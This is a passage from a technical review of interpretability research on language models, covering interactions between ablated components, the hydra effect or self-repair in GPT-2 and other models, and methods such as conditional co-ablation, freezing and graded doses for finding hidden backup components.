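The placeholder failure is therefore specific to these features and not a general result of moving the activations that far. Other kinds of damage were not specific to them, since the five other sets caused 8 to 54% of texts to break down into loops or fragments, compared with 4% for the original three. The evidence that all three features are needed together is weaker than the evidence that random directions do not produce the failure, because the confidence intervals for three features and for one feature at twice the dose overlap slightly.

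The dose accounted for much of another apparent interaction. When the researchers added the features instead of subtracting them, philosophical vocabulary appeared in 89% of the unrelated texts with all three features, but in none with only one feature at the same strength. Doubling the strength of the single feature raised this to 56%.

Other models gave mixed results. In Gemma-2-2B, adding three features together ruined 58% of unrelated texts, compared with 0% for one of them at the same strength and 1.7% for random directions of the same total length. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting three features ruined 21% of texts and subtracting one ruined none, but subtracting one at a larger dose, matched to the three combined, ruined 12.5%. With 24 texts in each group, the difference between 21% and 12.5% could be due to chance. A joint intervention should therefore be compared with the single interventions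 at their original doses, to measure the interaction, and with a single intervention of the same total length, to check whether a larger push in one direction would have the same effect.

### Interactions hidden inside single effects

Even an experiment that changes one component contains interactions, because the rest of the model is active at the same time. Vaidvanathan and colleagues demonstrate this for patching between an original prompt and an altered one. A researcher can run the original prompt and give one component its value from the altered prompt, or run the altered prompt and give the component its original value:

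- removal effect = original score − original score with the component altered
- restoration effect = altered score with the component restored − altered score.

Researchers have often treated both as measures of the component's importance. They are equal only if the component's contribution doesn't depend on the rest of the model. Otherwise

removal effect = restoration effect + interaction with everything else.

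In the AND case, removing one concept causes a loss of 1 and restoring it alone causes a gain of 0, a gap of +1. In the OR case, removal causes a loss of 0 and restoration a gain of 1, a gap of −1. The gap has the opposite sign to an interaction calculated from losses because the restoration test starts from the altered run. Heimersheim and Nanda, whom Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite, had already linked the disagreement between the tests to AND and OR structures.

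The researchers calculated both effects for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 on 1,000 pairs of prompts. They used the same task as Munigety, in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. The altered prompts replaced the names with three different ones, so that no name was repeated. The table shows three of the heads, numbered by layer and position.

| Head | Role | Removal effect | Restoration effect | Gap |
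|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name to the output | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | 1.082 | 0.020 | +1.062 |
| L10H7 | favours the wrong name | −1.249 | −1.614 | +0.365 |

Restoring L9H9 alone has a large effect, the largest of any head, but removing it from the intact model has little effect, ranking only twelfth. Compensation by other heads can produce this pattern. Restoring L5H5 alone does almost nothing because later heads have to act on the information it provides, yet removing it has the second-largest effect. Ranking heads by either measure alone would therefore misjudge one of these two.

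The two rankings of all the heads had a correlation of 0.51 on this task in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.15 in the medium version. The correlation was 0.996 on a subject–verb task whose two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. This fits the curvature formula, since similar prompts make both changes small. But similar prompts also hide relations. When the researchers swapped the two names instead of introducing new ones, the correlation rose to 0.92, but L5H5 and the three heads like it dropped out of the top 26. The altered prompt still contained a repeated name, so the comparison revealed little about these heads.

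Interactions are also rare in some of the artificial models that researchers use to check their methods. The interaction was effectively zero throughout 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs. A method can therefore succeed on such models even if it cannot handle the interactions in trained ones.

#### Pairs and groups of heads

An earlier study identified 26 of the 144 heads as the circuit for this task. Ablating those 26 lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75 logits, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If the effects added, ablating all 144 would lower it by 6.19, but the measured drop was 3.68, less than for the circuit alone. The difference, about −2.5 logits, is the interaction between the two groups. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact but push it toward the wrong name once the circuit is gone, so their apparent effect depends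 on which other heads the researcher has ablated.

Tests of pairs give more detail, but the sign of an interaction isn't enough to interpret it. Nine heads, including L5H5, supply information about the repeated name to four later heads, which pass it on. All 36 pairs with one head from each group had negative interactions, as one would expect of heads in series. The same four heads had positive interactions with the two heads that favour the wrong name. Without one of the four, the harm done by L10H7, one of those two, fell by half, from 1.25 to 0.62 logits, because L10H7 depends on that head. A positive interaction between two helpful components suggests overlap, as in the OR case, where either can replace the other. Between a helpful and a harmful component, it can mean that the harm depends on the helpful one. A map therefore has to record each component's individual effect as well as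 the interactions.

Measuring the gap between removal and restoration takes far fewer experiments than mapping all pairs of components. For each pair of prompts, it takes two ordinary runs plus two patched runs per component, or 290 runs for 144 heads, compared with 10,296 joint ablations to cover every pair of heads. A large gap is proof that the component interacts with something, but it doesn't show what.

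A gap near zero is much less informative. Head L11H2 had a gap of only +0.002, yet ablating the three main name-copying heads changed its contribution from −0.36 to +0.24. Removal tests the head with the rest of the model fully intact, while restoration tests it with the rest fully altered, and its contribution happened to be nearly the same in both. Its dependence on the three heads appeared only when the researchers ablated those heads and left everything else in place.

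## The hydra effect: how models compensate for what is removed

When researchers ablate part of a language model, later parts often change their contributions and restore some of what was lost. This is called self-repair, or the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. An ablation therefore measures the damage minus the repair, so a concept the model relies on heavily can appear to have little effect.

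### The experiment that named the effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). At the last token of each prompt, they ablated the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time, replacing it with the output from each of 15 other prompts in turn. Before and after each ablation, they measured every layer's direct effect on the score of the intact model's top-ranked token.

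If nothing downstream responded, the direct effects of the later layers would stay the same. The compensation is the amount by which they change:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before).

Suppose the ablated layer contributes 5 to the score and later layers compensate by adding 3.5. The score then falls by only 1.5, because the later layers have restored 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found roughly this share in the middle layers.

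The compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The relation was weak for early layers, which contribute little directly, and for the last layers, which have few layers after them.

Later layers compensated in two ways. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, attention layer 20 contributed more after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while the other attention layers barely changed. MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's score also lowered it less. The MLPs' share of the compensation grew with depth, and at layer 23 they supplied almost all of it. Where the compensation was most predictable, it therefore came mainly from MLPs lowering the score less, and hardly at all from attention layers contributing more.

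A toy model shows the difference. Component x passes on an input u, and a later component f responds to x, so the output is y = x + f. In the erasure case, f always equals −x. In the case that McGrath and colleagues call self-repair in a narrow sense, f is 0 while x works normally and becomes u when x fails. With u = 4, the values are:

| Case | Run | x | f | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | intact | 4 | −4 | 0 |
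| Erasure | x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow self-repair | intact | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Narrow self-repair | x ablated | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In both cases, f rises by 4 after the ablation and the total effect of x is zero. The cases differ only in what f contributes while x is intact, so a researcher who records only the change can't tell them apart.

It is unclear why models develop this ability, since nobody ablates their layers in normal use. Dropout, an early suggestion, cannot be the cause here because DeepMind trained this model without it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which rewards spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

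### Three name movers and their backups

The clearest example comes from the smallest version of GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of that name to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified eight other heads as their backups. The table shows measurements from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

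| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the right name, in logits | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Direct contribution of the eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |

Without the name movers, the model loses only 11% of the right name's lead, because the backups contribute 1.11 logits more than before. To check that this increase matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while keeping the backups' outputs fixed at their values from the intact run. The lead fell by a further 0.57 logits, only about half of 1.11, presumably because other components adjust when the backups can't.

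Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This is a strong OR-type interaction, in which either group can do much of the task without the other.

*Interpretability in the Wild* also found that heads which normally lower the right name's score did so less after the removal, and that one of them, L10H7, even began to raise it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces both this change and the backups' response to the loss of the name movers' output. The opposing heads attend to a name that earlier heads have already copied and lower its score, so they lower it less when the copying stops. The name movers' output also normally keeps the backups from attending to the right name, so they attend to it more once that output is gone.

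### Several causes or one rule

Whole layers and sentences about giving are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens and models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model's prediction improved after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded from this variation that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation, and identified two partial causes.

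One is normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so the factor by which the model divides it falls from S to S′ and everything that remains grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the drop, even though no later component has responded. Across many layers, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication.

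In the other cause, anti-erasure, later neurons respond to a head by opposing its effect, so removing the head also removes their opposition, as in the toy model's erasure case. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the strongest compensating neuron often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But different neurons compensated on different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

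Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, iterative inference. On this view, many layers each improve a running guess at the next token, so if one layer fails to do a task, a later layer that is able to can do it instead. The hypothesis fits the name movers, but they mention an apparent exception: heads that perform basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired.

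Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single explanation after all: the compensating units already oppose the signal in the intact model, as in the erasure case, and an ablation only releases this opposition. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner with the same wording except for one attribute. In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict. Giving these neurons their values from the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the lead for the right answer.

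They then describe every intervention on a core neuron by its place on one scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where v is the value that the researcher sets, m is the midpoint between the neuron's natural values on the two statements, and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own. At λ = 1 the neuron has its natural value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the statements, and at −1 it has its partner's value. The dose is therefore the distance of λ below 1.

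Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, m is 3 and Δ is −4, so zero ablation gives λ = −1.5. This pushes the activation below its value on the false statement, so the removal isn't neutral. If the two activations are 3.5 and 2.5, zero ablation gives λ = −6. The strength of the intervention therefore varies from pair to pair, and the experimenter doesn't choose it.

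For each later unit r, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of the right answer's lead disappeared when they gave the unit its value from the partner statement. They repeated this with the core at different values of λ and fitted a straight line:

contribution of r = own + γλ.

Here *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the slope. A unit with a negative slope, called a counterweight, contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope, called a relay, passes the signal on. Of 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. In the intact Gemma model, one counterweight lowered the right answer's lead by 2.1 logits, but after a large enough change in the core, it raised the lead by 3.9.

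The researchers fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance at these new values, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the naming task also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This may be lower than the earlier figure of 30% because moving one or two neurons between natural values probably changes the length of the final vector less than removing a whole head does.

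Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into parts on the same naming task. They write the direct contribution lost as D and the resulting fall in the right name's lead as H, so that

D − H = R + B + N.

Ablating ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL led to a total repair of 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally lower the score of a copied name and did so less after the ablation. The net change in all other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and normalisation supplied the remaining 0.14 or so. At least about a third of the repair therefore came from a reduction in suppression that was already present before the ablation. Because the 0.51 is only a net change, it could include further reductions in suppression, or backups that had been inactive.

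### A standing opposition or a backup that switches on

Ablating the signal completely can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing it at several strengths can. In the following invented example, a signal has a natural strength of 4. The standing counterweight always contributes minus half the signal, while the backup contributes nothing until the signal falls below 2.

| Signal strength | 6 | 4 (natural) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
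|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing counterweight | −3 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both units contribute 2 more when the signal is gone than when it is intact. But only the counterweight is active in the intact model, and only the counterweight responds to small reductions. When researchers strengthen the signal beyond its natural level, the counterweight counteracts it, while the backup stays at zero.

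Ahmad and colleagues have the first two kinds of evidence for some of their units. Their example counterweights oppose the right answer in the intact model, and the response at intermediate doses is close to linear. They did not try the third test, strengthening the signal, since their values of λ run from 1 down to −7. It would be a useful check because a backup for lost signals should not respond to a stronger one.

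A negative slope alone does not show that a unit opposes the answer in the intact model. A unit with own = 0.8 and γ = −0.3 contributes +0.5 at λ = 1 and +0.8 at λ = 0, so it helps throughout and helps more when the signal weakens. The eight backups in GPT-2 small may be like this, because together they contribute +0.57 in the intact model, which means they are already active and on balance favour the right name. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which behaviour to call "backup".

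Ahmad and colleagues also claim the straight-line rule only for λ between −1 and 1, and they found that the response levels off beyond −1. Zero ablation falls outside this range whenever zero doesn't lie between the neuron's two natural values, as in both numerical examples above. The rule has therefore not been shown to hold for some of the ablations it is meant to explain. Even within the range, Ahmad and colleagues accept that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

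Their evidence also comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer. They chose the 81 units for having weights that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about models in general.

Other results are mixed. As Gong and colleagues removed more of the three name movers, the backups contributed more. This fits a gradual response, although three heads allow only a few steps. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues blocked the signal that ablation normally removes from reaching the selected backup heads, but let every other component receive it. The backups' contribution hardly changed, so in that model at least, they seem to respond more to changes elsewhere in the network than to the missing signal.

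There is strong evidence that standing opposition is one cause of self-repair. Normalisation clearly contributes too when the removed component is large.

### Missing, understated and reactive edges

Self-repair can remove an edge from a concept map. If later components restore everything that concept A contributed, ablating A appears to do nothing. The edge from these backup components is missing too, because ablating them changes little while A still works. Researchers can reveal both edges only by intervening on more than one concept, for example by removing A and then testing possible backups.

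More often, self-repair makes the measured edge too small. No single correction works, because the amount of repair varies between heads and between tokens. If it were always 70%, researchers could divide every measured effect by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda are less concerned about studies that test only whether a component matters, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that their effects remain visible after partial repair. This helps researchers map which relations exist, but not measure their sizes.

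Repair can reverse the sign of an edge. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing name-copying heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the repair came to about 0.55 logits, so the correct name's lead rose slightly. Someone reading a map of total effects would wrongly conclude that these heads make the model worse at the task.

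In the 12-billion-parameter model, the same damage lowered the lead by about 0.38 logits, so the model compensated for less than a quarter of it. One reason is that its suppressing heads normally lowered the right name's lead by only 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the small model, so easing this suppression could restore less of the lead. A correction estimated in a small model may therefore be badly wrong in a large one.

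The large model still had backups, however. In a second test with 0.85 logits of damage, the correct name's lead fell by 0.58 when the model could respond freely and by 0.88 when the researchers held selected backup heads at their original outputs. The net repair was smaller but still enough to distort a map.

Finally, an edge can reflect the model's reaction to the experiment. A researcher who ablates the name movers and measures the backups will see the backups rise by 1.11 logits, and will draw an edge showing that name movers inhibit backups. If the name movers always inhibit the backups, the edge is correct for the intact model and should also appear under small interventions. If the backups switch on only after a severe loss, the edge describes a state that the model may never enter on ordinary text. Researchers therefore need to know which mechanism is right to decide which edges belong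 in a map of normal operation.

Normalisation produces the least informative edges of this kind. Removing a large component can rescale everything that remains, which slightly changes almost every readout. Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the vector's length most, or holding the normalisation factor at its original value.

They also warn that much of what looks like self-repair could be a side effect of pushing the model into states it never reaches by itself. Two controls count against this as a general explanation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with disturbances of the same size and found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed. Gong and colleagues found that removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the same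 backups.

### From heads and layers to concepts

McGrath and colleagues left open whether the hydra effect also applies to features. If it does, later layers should restore a concept after researchers remove its direction, and several studies report something like this.

In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removing a concept's direction at one place in a model never fully suppressed the concept at the final layer. Removing it at the deepest place worked best in 40 of 42 cases, which the paper attributes to fewer layers being left to rebuild the concept. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) avoids the problem by removing a direction at all 80 layers of its model, so that later layers can't write it back. This reduced derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

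*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. In one of these models, Ouro, removing a single concept direction during the second pass left all 42 tested answers unchanged, because later passes derived the concept again. Removing ten directions during the same pass left only 6 answers unchanged, apparently because the model could not rebuild that many directions from what remained.

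The fastest recovery occurs in a model trained on astronomical data instead of language. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports erasing a direction that represents an object's spatial extent. One attention step later, a linear probe could estimate that extent almost as well as in the intact model, with an R² of 0.909 compared with 0.912.

A concept's return after ablation counts as self-repair only if the later layer contributes more than it does in the intact model. The concept may return without such an increase because the later layer writes it in every run, whether or not researchers have removed an earlier copy. The later layer may also read the information from another token or from other features, which is one reason researchers often steer features instead of ablating them.

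Ahmad and colleagues make this comparison. Their units are mostly single neurons, many of which promote or suppress recognisable words such as "truth" or "illusion", so they are closer to concepts than whole heads are. But the researchers measured each unit's contribution to one verdict and did not test whether the model had rebuilt a representation of truth. A direct test would ablate SAE features at one layer and compare features at later layers with those in an intact run, over many concepts and doses. None of these studies has run this test for a large set of SAE features.

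### Recovery from steering

Models can also recover when researchers add a concept. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward an unrelated SAE feature. In one example, they strengthened a feature for human body positions while Llama-3.3-70B explained how to calculate a probability. The model began to write about standing and sitting, then said it had made a mistake and returned to probability, even though the steering continued.

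For each feature, the researchers chose a steering strength at which the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model marked where an answer explicitly started again and scored each attempt. In Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4% of the answers contained a new start, and 3.8% contained one that improved on the first attempt. This success rate was below 1% in the other four models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers started again.

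The large model stands out, but the comparison doesn't show that size is the cause, because the models also differ in design and training. The rates exclude any answer that drifted back to the subject without an explicit correction.

McKenzie and colleagues distinguish this recovery from the hydra effect, in which later layers compensate silently. Much of the recovery seems to work through the text. When they gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered copy's attempts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. The model can therefore correct itself just from reading its own off-topic words, without detecting the steering in its activations.

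The text explains less of what happens afterwards. A separate relevance score measured how well the steered model stayed on the subject after three different beginnings. The continuation scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length as the corrected text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having on-topic text to continue therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the particular wording of the correction or from a response inside the model.

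Some evidence suggests that internal features contribute to these corrections. The researchers selected 26 features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating comparable random features did not. The effect is modest, and the 26 features are too varied to identify as one mechanism for monitoring the answer.

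For a concept map, this kind of recovery mainly affects readouts from complete texts. If a judge scores a whole answer that starts on the steered concept and then leaves it, the score understates how strongly the intervention acted at first. A measurement from a single pass through the model would miss the recovery, because it takes many tokens to develop. A success rate of 3.8% would usually change an average only slightly, but the rate rose to 14.8% when the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting.

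The frequency of successful corrections also depended on steering strength, peaking just below the strength that McKenzie and colleagues had chosen as their standard. Weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and stronger steering made the text repetitive. Researchers who look for the strongest steering that still produces coherent text may therefore work in the range where recovery is most frequent.

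## Finding relations that self-repair hides

Suppose a researcher ablates concept A and sees no change in concept B. A may have no influence on B, later components may have compensated for its loss, or A may be a backup that matters only when something else fails. A single ablation can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher has to intervene on something besides A, hold part of the model fixed, or change A by a smaller amount.

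### Measuring each candidate twice

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find backups. The researcher chooses a set S of components that the model may be able to replace. She ablates every other component u twice, once with S intact and once with S removed, and ranks the components by

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S intact.

A backup has high growth. A component that matters equally in both states has a growth of zero, however important it is.

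The size of an effect covers the whole vocabulary, so the method doesn't require a known right answer. If ablating u changes the logit of token i by vᵢ, and the intact model gives that token a probability of pᵢ, then

size = sum over tokens of pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ is the average change weighted by pᵢ.

The researchers average this over prompts. Subtracting v̄ removes any change that is the same for every token, because such a change doesn't affect the probabilities.

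A small example shows why the second measurement is necessary. A primary component P and a backup b can each be 1 (present) or 0 (removed), and the output is P + (1 − P) × b. A third component, n, has no connection to the output.

| State | Output | Loss from ablating b | Loss from ablating n |
|---|---|---|---|
| P intact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P removed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

While P is intact, b and n can have the same activation, and ablating either one doesn't change the output. The output's slope with respect to b is 1 − P = 0, so the gradient doesn't distinguish b from n either. Real backups are seldom this hard to detect, so measurements on the intact model give some information about them.

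Removing all of S at once also captures interactions of every order. In the notation used earlier for joint losses, u's effect after the removal is L(S and u) − L(S). Each of these losses is a sum of interaction terms, and all terms without u cancel, so

change in u's effect = sum of all terms that contain u and at least one member of S.

In the earlier invented example, where concept C had no effect alone or in pairs, removing it after A and B has an effect of 7 − 4 = 3, which is the triple term. But the sum doesn't show whether it comes from single, pair or triple terms, and a pair term of +2 would cancel a triple term of −2.

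The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates. With three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in S, the method needs 283 runs per prompt besides the unaltered one. Testing each candidate with each member of S separately would take 567 runs and still omit the triples. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took about six minutes on one GPU.

### How well the method recovers backups

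Gong and colleagues tested the method on the three name movers in GPT-2 small and their eight known backups. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by chance.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best intact-model score, based on gradients | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
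| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |

Ablation after the removal does worse than growth because it also ranks highly the heads that were important all along.

The top of the growth ranking is less accurate than one might expect from 0.941. Only four of the first eight heads and six of the first twenty are known backups, although some of the others may be undocumented backups. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them put all eight known backups in the first twenty, but the overall difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

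The ranking depends on which components are in S, not only on how strongly removing them disturbs the model. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers selected the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40. Adding one irrelevant head to the correct set lowered the result to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Removing only one of the name movers gave 0.94, and removing two gave 0.97. In this circuit at least, leaving out name movers did less harm than including irrelevant heads.

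Researchers originally identified the eight backups by removing the name movers, so that list may favour any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five heads, chosen by their attention patterns, what they write and their small contributions in the intact model. Growth recovered these heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Three of the five were also on the original list, so the check is only partly independent.

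The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The researchers tested four groups of GPT-2 heads on three prompt forms and, in each of the twelve cases, compared growth with a separate measurement of how much repair each head carried. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, so growth is a weak predictor of which head will carry the repair.

They also removed four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, from each of eight other models. In every model, removing ten more heads chosen by growth did more damage than removing ten random heads, on average 6.7 times as much. But heads chosen by a gradient score from the intact model did 6.9 times as much damage as random heads on average, and one model, in which the ratio was about 22 for both rankings, raised both averages. The large advantage of growth over intact-model scores has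 therefore been shown only for the naming circuit.

### Freezing the response

The separate measurement of repair relied on freezing. After removing S, the researcher holds a suspected backup X at its output from the intact run, so that it can't respond:

repair by X = score with S removed − score with S removed and X frozen.

If the intact model scores 10, removing A lowers the score to 9, and removing A while freezing X lowers it to 5, then X's response to the removal restored 4 points.

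Freezing everything between A and the readout gives A's direct effect. The difference between this and A's effect in the free run is the net response of the later components, which includes both normal transmission and repair. If one later component passes on 2 points of A's influence and another restores 2 points when A is removed, the free and frozen runs agree even though both relations exist. Researchers can avoid this problem by freezing components one at a time or in small groups.

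A large loss from freezing X doesn't prove that X took over A's function. In the naming circuit, freezing the eight heads with the highest growth lowered the score by 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random heads. But freezing the eight heads with the highest gradient scores lowered it by 1.36, and none of them was a known backup head. Some heads repair the score by suppressing the right name less than before, and freezing such a head keeps its suppression at full strength.

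Gong and colleagues tested whether each selected group had the same function as the known backups. They removed each group together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the known backups. The right name's lead differed from the known-backup result by an average of 0.99 logits for the growth group, 1.24 for random groups and 2.70 for the gradient group, so the growth group was only modestly better than random on this measure. Its advantage was larger on the full output probabilities, whose KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from the known-backup result was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random groups.

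Freezing the normalisation factors also helps. It raised the ROC-AUC for growth from 0.941 to 0.983, because much of the other heads' apparent growth came from rescaling. The known backups kept about 80% of their growth with the factors frozen.

### Combining removal with restoration

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, study redundancy in circuit discovery, the search for a small set of connections that reproduces a behaviour. They describe the inputs to a component as forming AND, OR or ADDER gates. In their toy model, two heads each output 1, and a later unit receives the sum x:

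- For an AND gate, the unit outputs max(0, x − 1), which is 1 only if both heads are present.
- For an OR gate, it outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is 1 if either head is present.
- For an ADDER gate, it outputs x, so each head contributes separately. (Here the second head outputs 1.5.)

A greedy search tests connections by removing them one at a time, and discards those whose removal seems to make no difference. At an OR gate, it discards whichever connection it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the resulting circuit depends on the order of the search. A gradient method estimates each connection's effect with all the others intact, so it misses both.

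Restoring original values in an altered run has the opposite weakness, because it misses both inputs to an AND gate but reveals both inputs to an OR gate. Chen and colleagues run both searches and compare the connections they find. Those found only by removal are AND connections, those found only by restoration are OR connections, and those found by both are ADDER connections. Running both searches takes about twice as much work as running one, which is far less than testing every combination.

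In GPT-2 small, removing one connection labelled OR had little effect on the output, as expected for an OR gate. For connections labelled AND, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Nearly all the inputs to an OR gate came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, while AND gates usually combined different functions. Across three tasks, deleting a circuit found by both searches did more damage than deleting an equally large circuit found by removal alone, probably because a search by removal alone misses redundant routes that can still do the task.

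The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the removal search keeps many more than the restoration search, some ADDER connections appear only in the removal list and are wrongly labeled AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the same number from each search, but the boundary between the labels is still a convention.

Restoration can also miss a backup that contributes nothing in the intact model, because it copies the backup's value from the intact run, and restoring that value changes nothing. It works better when both routes are active and each hides the other's effect. The backup name movers are partly active in the intact model, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a negative interaction with the rest of the model lowers their removal scores. Restoration leaves out that interaction, so these heads score higher under restoration than under removal.

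### When redundancy inverts a ranking

Redundancy can make two standard measures of importance rank a model's components differently. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers. For each of their 20 components, Ye compared the size of the gradient for its weights with the accuracy lost when Ye ablated it. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting model it was −0.18.

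Many heads in the second layer of the sorting models had large gradients but seemed unimportant when ablated. Ablating one such head lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of them in a model together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares it with the loss from one head instead of the sum. The ten sorting models had 35 such heads, or 3.5 per model, so if the effects were additive, the joint loss would be about 11 points, about a quarter of the actual loss.

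Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of these components, but the joint ablations suggest that single ablations also understate it. When Ye removed only two components from each sorting model, performance fell by 25.4 points for the two whose importance gradients seemed to overstate most and by 13.9 points for the two whose importance they seemed to understate most, although the results varied widely between models. A ranking by single ablation is therefore not a safe standard for judging other rankings when components are redundant. Ye trained these tiny models from scratch, so the size of the discrepancy may not carry over to language models.

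### Several doses instead of one deletion

Reducing a concept by different amounts can reveal a backup that starts only after a large reduction. Suppose concept A contributes 4 points to a score, and a backup replaces A's whole contribution once it falls below 2. Deleting A has no effect on the score, but halving it lowers the score by 2. A researcher who tested only deletion would miss A's effect on the score.

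If the compensation is proportional and complete, the total effect is zero at every dose, and only freezing or measuring the later components can reveal the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues found roughly proportional responses in their tests. Gong and colleagues ran a further check by weakening the name movers in steps of a quarter. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead, in logits, the model lost when they then ablated a head as well.

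| Share of the name movers' output removed | 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating a known backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| Loss from ablating a random head | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.014 | −0.019 | −0.023 |

The backups' importance rises almost in a straight line from the first step, which is evidence against a sudden switch. But the values are averages over eight heads, and heads that each switch on suddenly at different points could also produce a nearly straight line.

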